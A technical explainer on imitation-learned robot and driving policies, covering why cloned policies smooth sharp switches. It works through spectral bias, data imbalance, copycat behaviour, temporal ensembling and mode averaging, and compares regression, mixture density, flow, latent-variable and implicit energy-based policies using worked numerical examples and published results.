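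| Cycles q | Strength in the step | Time to lose 99% of the error | Learned after 1 unit | Learned after 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 56 | 8% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.14 | 181 | 3% | 22% |
| 19 | 0.07 | 806 | 0.6% | 6% |

The slow waves put the vehicle on the correct side at most offsets, and the fast ones sharpen the transition between sides. Each wave adds 4 to the slope at x = 0 once it is fully learned. The learned parts of all the waves add up to a slope of about 5.8 after one unit of training, 16 after ten and 51 after a hundred. Straight ramps with these slopes would be 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04 wide. In the long run, the slope grows in proportion to the square root of training time, so halving the width of the transition takes four times as much training.

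These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how long a real policy needs to train. Basri and colleagues note that researchers still debate how much of a real network's performance the kernel account explains. A real dataset also has finitely many states, and once the network fits them all, the spacing between them sets the width of the band.

For camera policies, the shape of the input data also matters. When Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs along a flower-shaped curve, the network learned high-frequency waves more easily as the number of petals increased. The target function varied quickly along the curve but less quickly across the plane containing the curve. By the same reasoning, a policy may more easily learn to switch abruptly at a particular obstacle offset if the images on either side of that offset differ a lot.

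### Spectral bias in robot policies

Gyenes, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on cloned policies in *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning*. Their example of a task that needs a sharp response is inserting a peg into a socket, where a tiny difference in position determines whether the robot should push or reposition. The policies received point clouds, which are sets of 3D positions from depth cameras. Gyenes and colleagues replaced each coordinate with its sine and cosine at 16 wavelengths, from 4 metres down to 2 centimetres, so that two points with almost equal coordinates give the policy clearly different inputs. Tancik and colleagues show that such features make the kernel's eigenvalues fall off more slowly, so fast variations take less time to learn.

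On 16 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 demonstrations each, adding the features raised the success rate of one type of policy from 13% to 34%. On four tasks with a real robot, it raised the average score of a policy that also used colour images from 14.8% to 40.2%. Policies with the features moved more decisively and followed the demonstrations more closely than those without, which tended to hesitate before touching objects.

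Gyenes and colleagues also added random noise of about 5 centimetres to the points, enough to erase the fine geometry, and the policy with the features still succeeded in 24% of runs. About half of the improvement therefore does not depend on fine detail. They suggest that the features also make training work better, and they found that the network became more sensitive to slow variations as well as fast ones. The results support spectral bias as one cause of imprecise policies but do not measure how much of the gain comes from sharper switching.

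Other remedies change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) attributes spectral bias to optimisers that use only the gradient, and develops one that also uses the curvature of the error. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer gradient-based optimiser, learns the components of a dataset more evenly than ordinary gradient descent. The first paper focuses on networks that represent signals such as images and the second on imbalanced data, so it is unclear how much either optimiser would sharpen a cloned policy's responses.

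A response can also vary quickly over time rather than across states. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) splits demonstrated action chunks, the short sequences of actions that many policies predict together, into slow and fast components. On two simulated benchmarks, the slowest 30% or so of the components typically carried 90% of the power (the sum of squared strengths), so a policy could lose all the faster ones and only 10% of the power. *OMP* (2025) finds an additional bias in MeanFlow, a training objective that lets a generative policy produce its action in a single step by learning an average over the whole denoising process. In an artificial test, this averaging weakened an 8 Hz signal to about 1/64 relative to a 1 Hz signal. But the signal described the path from noise to action, so the result does not show that the robot itself would turn too slowly.

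*Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal* (2026) describes the opposite failure, arguing that diffusion policies tend to overfit meaningless fast variations in demonstrations, which makes the robot jerky. This is compatible with the kernel account, in which policies learn fast components late but do learn them, including those caused by a demonstrator's trembling hand. Longer training therefore sharpens real switches but also reproduces noise.

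### Rare moments carry little weight

Ten minutes of driving at twenty decisions a second gives 12,000 recorded moments. A single half-second swerve takes up ten of them, or 0.08% of the data. If the driver steered at full rate throughout the swerve and the policy steers straight, each of the ten squared errors is 1, which adds 10/12,000 = 0.0008 to the mean squared error. A steering error of 0.03 at every moment would add about the same amount. Slightly better lane keeping can therefore reduce the mean squared error as much as learning the swerve.

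*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) gives an upper bound on the loss for any one behaviour. If a behaviour makes up a share ρ of the data and training stops at an average loss of J, the loss on that behaviour can be as high as J/ρ, which it reaches if the policy has learned everything else perfectly. The swerve's share is 0.00083, so a final loss of 0.0005 allows an average squared error of 0.0005/0.00083 = 0.6 during the swerve. That is a steering error of about 0.77, where full rate is 1.

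Robot manipulation has the same imbalance. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a gripper moving a bottle. The grasp is short and decisive, while the transfer takes up much of the recording and can follow many acceptable paths. They therefore score policies only on the decisive moments.

Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. For *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues built a dataset of 100 hours of simulated driving and found that performance in unfamiliar conditions could get worse with more training data. They attribute this to ordinary driving increasing faster than the variety of unusual events as the dataset grows.

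Rarity and spectral bias also reinforce each other. Basri and colleagues show that, for inputs on a circle, the time to learn a wave of frequency q is proportional to q²/p, where p is the local density of the data. Recordings of the swerve demonstrator would be sparse near the switch, and if they were ten times sparser there, the switch's high-frequency components would take ten times as long to learn. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that spectral bias persists when data is unevenly spread, and proposes loss functions that change how quickly a network learns different frequencies.

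The simplest correction is to repeat the rare moments during training or give them a larger weight. Each of the ten swerve moments would have to count about 133 times as much as an ordinary moment for the ten together to make up 10% of the total weight. This speeds up learning at the switch but adds no new observations. The network might memorise the ten images, along with any mistakes the driver made, or swerve at harmless objects that look similar. If the network can fit every recording exactly and trains for long enough, the weights also make much less difference, because no errors remain for them to amplify.

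### Copying the previous action

Many policies receive information about the recent past, such as earlier images, earlier actions or the current speed. They often need this, since a single image does not show how fast another car is approaching. But actions usually change little from one moment to the next, so a policy can score well by repeating the previous action, which researchers call the copycat problem.

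Suppose the driver in the ten-minute drive steers straight except during the swerve. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only twice, when the swerve begins and when it ends. Its mean squared error is 2/12,000 = 0.00017, about a fifth of the error of a policy that ignores the swerve. During a rollout, however, the previous action is the policy's own. The vehicle starts out driving straight, so it never swerves.

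A policy that copies only in part responds late. Suppose it returns 80% of the previous action plus 20% of the correct one. In a test on recordings, it steers at 0.2 at the first moment of the swerve and at the correct 1 from the second moment on, because by then the driver's previous action was also 1. In a rollout it has to build on its own weak start:

uₙ = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

which gives 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and so on. It reaches 0.67 after five steps and 0.89 after ten, by which time the driver's swerve would be over. The recordings hide this delay almost entirely, since they supply the correct previous action at every step.

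Codevilla and colleagues observed a related failure, which they named the inertia problem. Their policies stopped too often and had difficulty setting off again. A car stopped at a red light stays still in most of the recorded moments, so the training data strongly associate low speed with not accelerating. They kept speed as an input because the policy needs it to learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed, but they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the same image features. This was meant to make the features capture visual signs of how fast the car should move, such as free space, curves and traffic lights, so that the policy would depend less on the measured speed.

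### Averaging predictions during execution

Even if the network switches at the right moment, the robot may not. A policy that predicts action chunks at every step produces several predictions for the same moment, each based on a different observation. Temporal ensembling averages them. Huang and colleagues use the plain average, which can be written as

ūₜ = (1/H) Σₕ uₜ|ₜ₋ₕ, with h running from 0 to H − 1

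where uₜ|ₜ₋ₕ is the action for step t that the policy predicted from the observation at step t − h. In their simulated tests H was 8. The benefit is smoother and steadier motion. If the eight predictions had independent random errors, the average would reduce their typical size by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Now suppose an obstacle comes into view at step 0. All chunks predicted before then contain straight driving, and all chunks predicted from then on contain full steering to the left. At step 0 only one of the eight predictions takes the obstacle into account:

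| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that call for +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Executed action | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |

The network switches instantly, but the vehicle's steering ramps up gradually. Over eight steps, the vehicle loses 3.5 steps' worth of steering compared with steering at full rate throughout. In the swerve example, a vehicle starting at x = 0 would end at 0.115 instead of 0.15. It still passes safely, but its margin over the required 0.1 shrinks from 0.05 to 0.015. Short corrections are weakened more, because one that lasts four steps never exceeds half strength.

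Ensembling smooths a sharp turn only when the overlapping predictions disagree. If the obstacle had been visible for a while and every chunk placed the turn at the same step, the average would keep the turn sharp. Ensembling therefore mainly smooths responses to surprises, along with turns whose timing the policy keeps revising. When some chunks go left around the obstacle and others go right, the average can point straight at it, which is an example of mode averaging.

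Other stages between the network and the motors can smooth the motion. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) compares the errors in a diffusion policy's predicted actions with those that remain after execution, which acts as a low-pass filter. In a test on data dominated by fast oscillations, execution reduced the slow part of the squared error by a factor of about 5 and the fast part by about 16,000. This helps when the fast part is noise, but such a strong filter would presumably also weaken a real correction that was equally fast.

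### Separating the causes

A practical way to find the cause is to run the recorded observations from one sharp response through the policy in order and plot its actions next to the demonstrator's. The observations stay the same from test to test, so any difference in the policy's actions comes from whatever was changed between tests. A test for the copycat problem must give the policy its own previous actions instead of the recorded ones.

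| Change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|
| Turn ensembling off and keep the same network | The ramp becomes up to H − 1 steps shorter |
| Keep the images and alter only the past actions in the input | The output follows the altered actions |
| Retrain without past actions | The delay disappears |
| Train longer on the same data | The error at recorded states near the switch falls and the band narrows |
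| Give the recordings near the switch more weight | The band narrows after the same number of training steps |
| Add demonstrations inside the band | The band shrinks towards the spacing of the new recordings |
| Raise a cap on the Lipschitz constant | The band narrows, at best in proportion to 1/L |

Ensembling and the altered past actions make sense to try first, since neither requires retraining. The training error near the switch then helps to choose between longer training and more data. If the swerve demonstrations leave a gap between −0.05 and 0.05, the clone already fits all of them, and only new recordings inside the gap can narrow its band. Recordings at −0.01 and 0.01, for example, would allow a band of 0.02. If the dataset already contains those recordings and the policy still steers at only 0.2 when x = 0.01, training has not yet fitted them.

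Each comparison should use several training runs, because a narrower band after a single retraining could be due to chance. Codevilla and colleagues found that policies trained on the same data differed considerably in driving performance when only the random initial weights and the order of the training examples changed.

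## Averaging two valid actions, and how it differs from smoothing one sharp response

A cloned policy can also return a halfway action because the demonstrations contain two different actions for the same observation, which is called mode averaging. On a plot it can look just like a smoothed switch, but longer training and more recordings of the same kind do not remove it.

### Why squared error selects the mean

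Take a single observation and suppose that the demonstrated action A varies, with mean m. If the policy returns y, its expected squared error is

E[(y − A)²] = (y − m)² + E[(A − m)²]

This follows from writing y − A as (y − m) + (m − A) and expanding the square. The cross term, 2(y − m)E[m − A], vanishes because A equals m on average. The remaining terms are the variance of the demonstrated actions, which is the same whatever the policy returns, and (y − m)², which is zero when y = m.

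Bishop (1994) derives the same result for neural networks in *Mixture Density Networks*. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, least-squares training produces a network that outputs the mean target value for each input. This is useful in classification, because the mean of labels coded as 0 and 1 is the probability of the class. Bishop warns that for continuous quantities, the average of several correct values may not be correct.

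### A free choice near the centre

In a variant of the swerve example, whenever a run starts within 0.05 of the centre, the demonstrator picks a side by tossing a fair coin and steers that way at full rate until the vehicle reaches the obstacle. Both sides are safe, since even a vehicle that starts at 0.05 and steers right ends at −0.10. The demonstrator handles runs that start further out as before.

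Consider only the first decision of each run. Near the centre, half of these actions are +1 and half are −1, so an output of y has an expected squared error of

½(y − 1)² + ½(y + 1)² = y² + 1

The error is smallest at y = 0, where it equals 1 and the policy drives into the obstacle. A policy that always steered left would pass the obstacle safely every time, but its error would be 2.

At x = 0.02, the clone of the original demonstrator steers at 0.4, which is weak but in the right direction. The steering strengthens as the vehicle moves away from the centre, and it passes at 0.15, compared with 0.17 for the demonstrator. The averaging policy returns 0, so the vehicle stays at 0.02 and fails.

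| Change | Original demonstrator | Coin-tossing demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Add recordings at −0.01 and 0.01 | The transition band can shrink to 0.02 | The best output stays at 0 |
| Add recordings at −0.001 and 0.001 | The band can shrink to 0.002 | The best output stays at 0 |
| Use a larger network or train longer | The network can fit a steeper switch | The network fits the mean more closely |
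| Lowest possible squared error at x = 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

More data can make the policy worse. With a single recording at some offset, a network that fits it exactly returns +1 or −1, and either is safe. With n recordings, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the network returns their average, which is typically about 1/√n from zero. With 100 recordings, the policy therefore steers at only about 0.1.

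The plots become hard to tell apart when training uses whole runs, because vehicles then cross the central range after the coin toss. Vehicles steering left reach x = 0.035 from nine starting offsets in the range (0.035, 0.025 and so on down to −0.045), while those steering right reach it from two (0.035 and 0.045). The mean action there is (9 − 2)/11 = 0.64, close to the 0.70 that the smoothed clone returns. The averaging policy therefore also changes gradually from full right to full left, but the ramp stays the same width however many runs we add.

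### A driver with a destination

Whether a policy averages two actions depends on what it observes, so averaging can occur even when the demonstrator does not act at random. Suppose that, instead of tossing a coin near the centre, the driver goes left when the destination is on the left and right when it is on the right. The destination then predicts the action perfectly. But if the policy does not receive the destination, and the two destinations are equally common, its training data look the same as before and its best output is still 0.

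If the policy receives the destination as an input, coded as d = +1 for left and −1 for right, it can return u = d near the centre, and the lowest possible error falls from 1 to 0. If it instead receives only a turn signal that matches the destination 80% of the time, the best output with the left signal on is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and an error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 remains. This gentle left turn is easy to mistake for a sharp left turn that the policy has smoothed.

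Supplying the missing variable can turn an averaging problem into a smoothing problem. If the inputs included the destination's compass bearing, the driver's choice would switch as that bearing passed straight ahead. The network would then have to learn a sharp response to that input, and more data near the switch would help.

In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) treated the choice of which way to turn at an intersection as high-level reasoning. He left that choice to a symbolic system, which he combined with the steering networks.

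The driver's own earlier choice can be another missing variable. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, point out that people relate their current actions to past ones to commit to one side of an obstacle. Including past actions in the input would give the policy information about which side the driver had picked, but would risk the copycat problem. It would not help with the first decision, because no earlier choice exists yet.

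### What sparse recordings leave open

Suppose one recording has the action −1 at x = 0.010 and another has +1 at x = 0.011. The demonstrator may have chosen freely between the two actions, or may follow a fixed rule that switches somewhere between the two offsets. Such a rule needs a slope of at least 2/0.001 = 2,000 somewhere in that interval, which is consistent with the data. For any finite set of recordings in which no state occurs twice, some deterministic rule with a finite Lipschitz constant fits every action exactly.

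We can therefore use the recordings to rule out a deterministic rule only if we assume a limit on how finely the demonstrator can respond. If the driver cannot perceive differences in offset below 0.005, opposite actions at offsets 0.001 apart must have a cause other than the difference in offset. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty for robot data in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. When actions from nearby states are grouped together, it can be hard to tell whether they differ because one state allows several actions or because the demonstrator acts differently in different states.

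The most direct evidence comes from showing the demonstrator the same state several times, which a simulator makes possible. If the demonstrator responds differently even once, that rules out any fixed rule based on that state alone. Identical responses are weaker evidence that there is such a rule. A demonstrator who picks between two actions with equal probability would give five identical responses in 1 of 16 tests and ten in 1 of 512, but one who picks the same action 90% of the time would give five identical responses in 59% of tests.

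Where exact repeats are impossible, denser recordings across the suspected switch can help. If the demonstrator follows a rule with one threshold, every right turn will fall on one side of it and every left turn on the other. Only 20 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses are sorted this way, in either order. Neither test can distinguish a random choice from one that depends on an unrecorded destination, so it also helps to record plausible reasons for the choice and check whether the disagreement disappears once they are known.

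### ALVINN's steering units and mixture density networks

ALVINN's output format offered some protection against averaging. Pomerleau trained the row of steering units to produce a hill of activation centred on the correct direction. To steer, the system found the most active unit and took the centre of mass of the activation around it. Pomerleau used the centre of mass to allow finer steering corrections.

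If half the demonstrations at some observation went left and half went right, least-squares training would still average them, but the result would be a half-height hill on each side with almost nothing in the middle. The direction read off around the highest unit would then be a turn to one side, whereas a network with a single steering output would go straight. This works only if the hills are far enough apart. Two equal bell-shaped hills merge into one, with its peak in the middle, if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart.

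Lecture slides from Interactive Systems Labs describe a hidden unit in ALVINN that supported both a shallow left turn and a shallow right turn, while other hidden units determined which was correct. A single steering number could not have represented both options.

Bishop's mixture density network represents several answers explicitly. For each observation o, the network outputs the weights, centres and widths of a few bell curves, which together describe the distribution of the action a:

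p(a | o) = Σᵢ αᵢ(o) N(a; μᵢ(o), σᵢ(o)²)

The weights αᵢ are positive and sum to 1, and N is the normal density with centre μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Training raises the probability density of the demonstrated actions. For the coin-tossing demonstrator, two curves centred at −1 and +1, each with weight ½, would be enough.

The mean of this mixture is still 0, so the controller has to pick one of the curves. Bishop picked the one with the largest weight and obtained a function with jumps, even though every output of the network is continuous. Picking the curve with the largest weight can also sharpen a smoothed switch. If the weight on +1 rises gradually as 0.5 + 10x across the transition band of the original swerve example, the controller still switches at x = 0 and at full strength.

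Bishop tested the method on a simulated robot arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 long. The network took a target position for the hand and output the joint angles. The arm can reach many positions with its elbow either up or down, and averaging the two solutions always straightens the elbow, which puts the hand at the edge of its reach. After training on 1,000 examples, the least-squares network missed the target by 0.0578 (root mean square) and the mixture density network by 0.0053.

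A moving vehicle must also keep to the side it has chosen. Suppose the controller in the coin-tossing example picked a new side at random at every step while the vehicle was within 0.05 of the centre. Starting from x = 0, the vehicle would pass safely in only about 13% of runs, because later picks would often cancel earlier ones. Block and colleagues mention this kind of oscillation as a possible cause of collisions.

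### What a latent code has to carry

Datres and colleagues analyse newer policies that can represent several actions. In their definition of conditional multimodality, the demonstrated actions for an observation s fall into K(s) separate sets, or modes, with a distance Δ(s) > 0 between the closest two. If K(s) is 1, there is no choice to represent. The original swerve demonstrator has K = 1 everywhere, including at the switch. The coin-tossing demonstrator has K = 2 and Δ = 2 at its first decisions near the centre.

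A latent-variable policy gives the network an extra input, a code z. In training, an encoder sees the demonstrated action and compresses it into z, and a decoder reconstructs the action from z and the observation. At run time there is no demonstrated action, so the policy draws z from a distribution called the prior. The decoder can reproduce the demonstrated side only if z contains it, and Datres and colleagues prove how much information this takes. If the observation offers K modes, then

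I ≥ H − h(ρ) − ρ ln(K − 1)

where I is the information that z carries about the action beyond what the observation reveals, H is the uncertainty about the mode given the observation, and ρ is the share of reconstructions that miss the demonstrated mode. The function h(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) allows for these errors. For a fair choice between two sides, H = ln 2 = 0.693. Perfect recovery needs all of it, while recovery in 90% of cases needs at least 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

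Training usually limits this information. It minimises R + βD, where R is the reconstruction error and D measures how far the code for each action departs from the prior. D is never smaller than I. A policy that ignores the code has D = 0 and some reconstruction error C, so the best policy's total cannot exceed C. Therefore I ≤ C/β, and when β is large the code can carry little information about which side the demonstrator chose.

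On a simulated task with two routes, C was 0.459, which rules out 90% recovery for any β above 0.459/0.368 = 1.25. In practice the policy failed at much lower values, succeeding in 90% of runs at β = 0.1, 17% at β = 0.31 and none at β = 0.62. ACT, a well-known policy that predicts action chunks, uses β = 10 by default, which Datres and colleagues expect to produce policies with a single mode. The exact limit on β varies with the task because C does.

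Other penalties compare only the overall distribution of codes with the prior. Each code can then still indicate its action's mode, but the prior may produce codes that the decoder cannot use. With one such penalty, codes from the encoder led to valid paths 72% of the time, compared with 57% for codes from the prior.

### Sharp transitions in noise space

Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into an action. For a fixed observation, a deterministic sampler is a function G from the noise to the action. If G has Lipschitz constant L and two modes are separated by a gap Δ, the regions of noise that lead to them must be at least Δ/L apart, and the noise between those regions produces actions that belong to neither mode. This is the same geometry as the transition band, with noise in place of the vehicle's offset.

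For the coin-tossing demonstrator, let G(n) = Ln, cut off at −1 and +1, with n drawn from a standard normal distribution. The policy gives an intermediate action whenever |n| is below 1/L:

| Lipschitz constant L | Share of intermediate actions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38% |
| 20 | 4% |
| 200 | 0.4% |

Datres and colleagues prove a general lower limit on B, the probability of an action outside every mode:

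B ≥ (N − 1) Δ φ(q) / 2L

Here N is the number of modes that the policy produces with probability above a threshold τ, φ is the standard normal density, and q is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability τ. A policy that covers more modes, or modes further apart, must either have a steeper G or produce more invalid actions. The guaranteed minimum share of invalid actions can be well below what a real sampler produces. With L = 20 and τ = 1%, the minimum is 0.13% for the swerve example, while the simple ramp produces 4%.

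Capping the Lipschitz constant with respect to the noise therefore makes it harder for the policy to keep several modes. A G that is steep in the noise need not make the policy respond sharply to the observation, because the noise and the observation are separate inputs.

### Navigation and tissue grasping

Datres and colleagues tested these ideas on four simulated navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy had to predict the whole 60-step path, without replanning, from one picture of the starting position, the obstacles and the goals. The table compares a regression policy with a flow policy. Steepness is the largest measured sensitivity of the path to the noise, divided by the distance between routes.

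| Task | Valid routes | Regression success | Flow success | Steepness of the flow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0% | 94% | 7.9 |
| Sequential | 4 | 0% | 91% | 17.7 |
| Radial | 16 | 0% | 49% | 2.6 |
| Corridor | 16 | 0% | 44% | 1.7 |

The regression policy predicted a path between the valid routes on every task. On the tasks with 16 routes, the flow policy found nearly all of the routes but failed in more than half of its runs. When the researchers moved gradually between the noise inputs that produced two valid routes, about half of the inputs in between produced invalid paths, compared with almost none on the two easier tasks. This fits the predicted trade-off, although tasks with 16 routes may also be harder for other reasons.

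The regression policy minimised absolute rather than squared error, so the derivation of the mean does not strictly apply to it. For an even split between −1 and +1, every output from −1 to +1 has the same expected absolute error of 1, so training does not push the network's output away from the middle. With a 55–45 split, the more common action would have the lowest error.

A real surgical robot had to grasp bowel tissue in a model abdomen at one of two safe places, on either side of a forbidden area. The researchers recorded 45 demonstrations for each side and tested each policy in 20 trials. The regression policy grasped the forbidden area all 20 times. The flow policy succeeded 19 times and used both sides. One latent-variable policy succeeded 17 times but always chose the same side, so it lost half of the demonstrated behaviour.

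### How often demonstrations contain a real choice

To find out whether common robot datasets contain such choices, Datres and colleagues built a diagnostic that estimates the number of modes at a given state. It collects similar states from other demonstrations, along with the 10 or 30 actions that followed each. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to the states and actions together and uses it to predict the distribution of actions at the exact given state. Predicting at that state is meant to remove differences that arise only because the neighbouring states differ. The diagnostic then counts the peaks in the predicted distribution that hold at least 2.5% of the probability. On the navigation tasks, its estimates of 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 almost exactly matched the true numbers of modes.

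| Dataset | Estimated modes, 10 / 30 actions | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (overlap with target, up to 1) | 1.068 / 1.005 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Kitchen (goals out of 4) | 1.143 / 1.231 | 2.76 | 2.53 |
| BlockPush (goals out of 2) | 1.136 / 1.164 | 1.99 | 0.47 |
| LIBERO (success) | 1.014 / 1.027 | 94% | 92% |
| Meta-World (success) | 1.037 / 1.067 | 58% | 34% |
| Tissue grasping (success) | 1.468 / 2.267 | 0% | 95% |

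The scores are from the end of training. For the first three datasets, the policies received the state rather than images. The flow policy had reached 1.61 on BlockPush earlier in training. Regression was competitive on the simulated benchmarks, but one latent-variable policy beat it on Meta-World, reaching 74%. The datasets contain little multimodality, so such gains probably come from something other than modelling it, which is consistent with separate tests by Pan and colleagues.

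BlockPush also shows how a task can look multimodal without being multimodal at each state. The robot may push its two blocks in either order, and the regression policy used both orders about equally often across runs. The policy returns only one action for a given state, so differences between the states it encountered must have determined the order.

An estimate above 1 from the diagnostic may reflect a rapid switch rather than a free choice. Near the original swerve demonstrator's switch, bell curves fitted to the states on either side would overlap, so the diagnostic could count two modes where there is only one.

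An estimate close to 1 does not rule out important choices either, because it averages over the whole dataset. Datres and colleagues note that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start of a task or where paths divide. If 2% of the sampled states offered two options and the rest only one, the average would be 1.02, about the same as for LIBERO. Yet every run might pass through a state with two options.

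## Whether other forms of policy keep sharp responses

A policy can avoid the continuity limit on the clone's steering if its network scores or samples possible actions instead of outputting one directly. But the policy may not learn a sharp switch even if it can represent one, and learning one may not improve its performance in rollouts.

### Choosing the action with the lowest energy

An implicit policy uses a network that takes an observation and a candidate action and returns a single number, the energy E(o, a). The lower the energy, the better the action suits the observation. To act, the policy searches for the action with the lowest energy:

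π(o) = argminₐ E(o, a)

The chosen action can jump even though the energy changes continuously with the observation. Suppose the energy has one valley at a left turn and another at a right turn. As the obstacle moves across, one valley rises and the other sinks. When the sinking valley becomes the lower of the two, the policy switches from one turn to the other without going through the actions between them.

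Florence and colleagues prove that such an energy exists for a very wide class of rules. They draw the demonstrator's rule as a graph, with states on one axis and actions on the other, and define each point's energy as its distance to the graph. Moving a point by some amount cannot change its distance to the graph by more than that amount, so this energy has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however abrupt the rule is.

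In the swerve example, the graph consists of a line at u = +1 for positive offsets and a line at u = −1 for negative ones. The proof requires both lines to include their end points, so both actions count as correct at x = 0. For offsets of zero or more, the energy is

E(x, u) = min( |u − 1|, √(x² + (u + 1)²) )

where |u − 1| is the distance to the left-turn line and the square root is the distance to the end of the right-turn line. Negative offsets mirror this.

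| Action u | Energy at x = −0.02 | Energy at x = 0 | Energy at x = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

No energy in the table changes by more than 0.02, yet the action with the lowest energy switches from −1 to +1. The clone's action at x = 0.02, a left turn of 0.4, has an energy far above the lowest.

A trained network can only approximate this energy. If its error is at most ε, it gives the correct action a score of at most ε, because the true energy there is 0. The chosen action scores no higher, so its true energy is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.005, the policy always steers at a rate of at least 0.99, and it can choose the wrong side only at offsets within 0.01 of zero.

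However, full-strength steering is not always safe. With errors of this size, the policy could steer right at x = 0.005 and left at x = −0.005. The vehicle would then alternate between these two offsets until it hit the obstacle.

An energy network can have a gentle slope where a regression network needs a steep one, but its errors must be very small. At x = 0.001, the energy for left is only 0.001 lower than the energy for right, so the network must be accurate to within 0.0005 to guarantee the correct side.

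### Learning an energy from demonstrations

Demonstrations do not include energies, so training has to create them by comparison. For each recorded pair, Florence and colleagues generate counterexamples, which are other actions for the same observation, and minimise the InfoNCE loss:

loss = −log [ e^(−E(o, a)) / (e^(−E(o, a)) + Σⱼ e^(−E(o, ãⱼ))) ]

Here a is the recorded action and the ãⱼ are the counterexamples. Training lowers the energy of the recorded action relative to the others.

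This loss favours a steeper energy than the gentle one from the proof. At x = 0.02, with the opposite turn as the only counterexample, energies of 0 and 0.02 give the recorded action a probability of just 50.5%. Raising this to 99% takes a difference of 4.6 between the two energies. For the opposite turn to reach 99% at x = −0.02 as well, the difference has to change by 9.2 over a distance of 0.04, a slope of 230. Spectral bias could therefore slow this kind of training too. But the policy chooses the right action whenever the difference has the right sign, so it may switch correctly long before the loss is low.

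The policy must also find the action with the lowest energy, which is harder when actions have more dimensions. In the simplest version, it draws up to 16,384 random actions, favours those with low energy and searches around them in ever smaller steps. That many points would form a grid with 128 values per dimension for a two-dimensional action, but only about seven per dimension for a five-dimensional one. In one of Florence and colleagues' tests, this search failed beyond five dimensions. For larger action spaces, they either had the policy choose the action one dimension at a time or used Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves a candidate towards lower energy and adds a little noise.

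### The 2021 results

Florence and colleagues' implicit networks sharply reproduced the jumps in one-dimensional functions that regression networks had smoothed. Training can therefore produce a sharp switch, at least with one input and one output.

Their particle task tests this in more dimensions. A scripted demonstrator sends a particle towards one goal and switches to a second goal as soon as the particle comes within a fixed radius of the first. With 2,000 demonstrations, implicit policies succeeded in 95% of runs in up to 16 dimensions, while regression policies did so in up to 8. The task was meant to isolate the switch, so the demonstrator never chooses at random. But the inputs do not include whether the particle has already reached the first goal, so the policy has to infer this from the particle's motion. This may account for part of the difficulty.

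In simulated pushing, a robot arm moves a block to one target or to two in turn:

| Success rate | One target, state input | Two targets, state input | One target, camera input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit policy | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Mixture density network | 100% | 99.7% | 10.0% |
| Regression | 98.3% | 89.7% | 87.0% |

When the policy received the state directly, a mixture density network did as well as the implicit policy, so an energy function was not necessary in that case. But with camera images as input, the mixture density network did much worse than regression.

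The largest differences came in tests on a real robot arm. When the arm had to push a block into a fixture with a 1-millimetre tolerance, the implicit policy scored 83.3% and regression 6.7%, with half credit for partial insertion. The implicit policy also differed in having a network twice as wide and larger training batches. On three other pushing and sorting tasks, it scored 1.6 to 2.5 times as high as regression.

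Regression did better than implicit policies in other tests. On one kitchen dataset, regression scored 2.15 and the implicit policy 1.51. Regression also did better on several simulated walking and running tasks, including one where it scored 11,758 against 4,040. Florence and colleagues point out that the demonstrator for most of these tasks was a trained network with a continuous policy, and that they had tuned the implicit policies for human demonstrations.

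The sweeping task, in which a policy pushes small particles into a target zone, shows how much the rest of the network matters. The best implicit policy beat the best regression policy by 7 points, but the two used different image encoders. With the encoder that suited regression, the average difference was about 1.5 points.

### Why implicit policies are hard to train

*Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (Ta, Cousineau and colleagues, 2022) describes many failed attempts to improve on this method. Florence and colleagues had said their loss approximates the likelihood of the recorded actions. Ta and colleagues show that this holds only if the counterexamples are sampled uniformly, and uniform sampling is impractical for actions with many dimensions.

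They also found a mistake in the Langevin sampling. With a step size λ and standard normal noise ω, the correct update is

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ − (λ/2) ∂E/∂a + √λ ω

but the published method in effect used λω as the noise term. With λ = 0.01, the noise is then 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the samples no longer follow the distribution that the energy defines. Yet the incorrect formula produced better policies than the correct one. On some tasks it helped to reduce the noise even further, which placed the counterexamples very close to the recorded actions.

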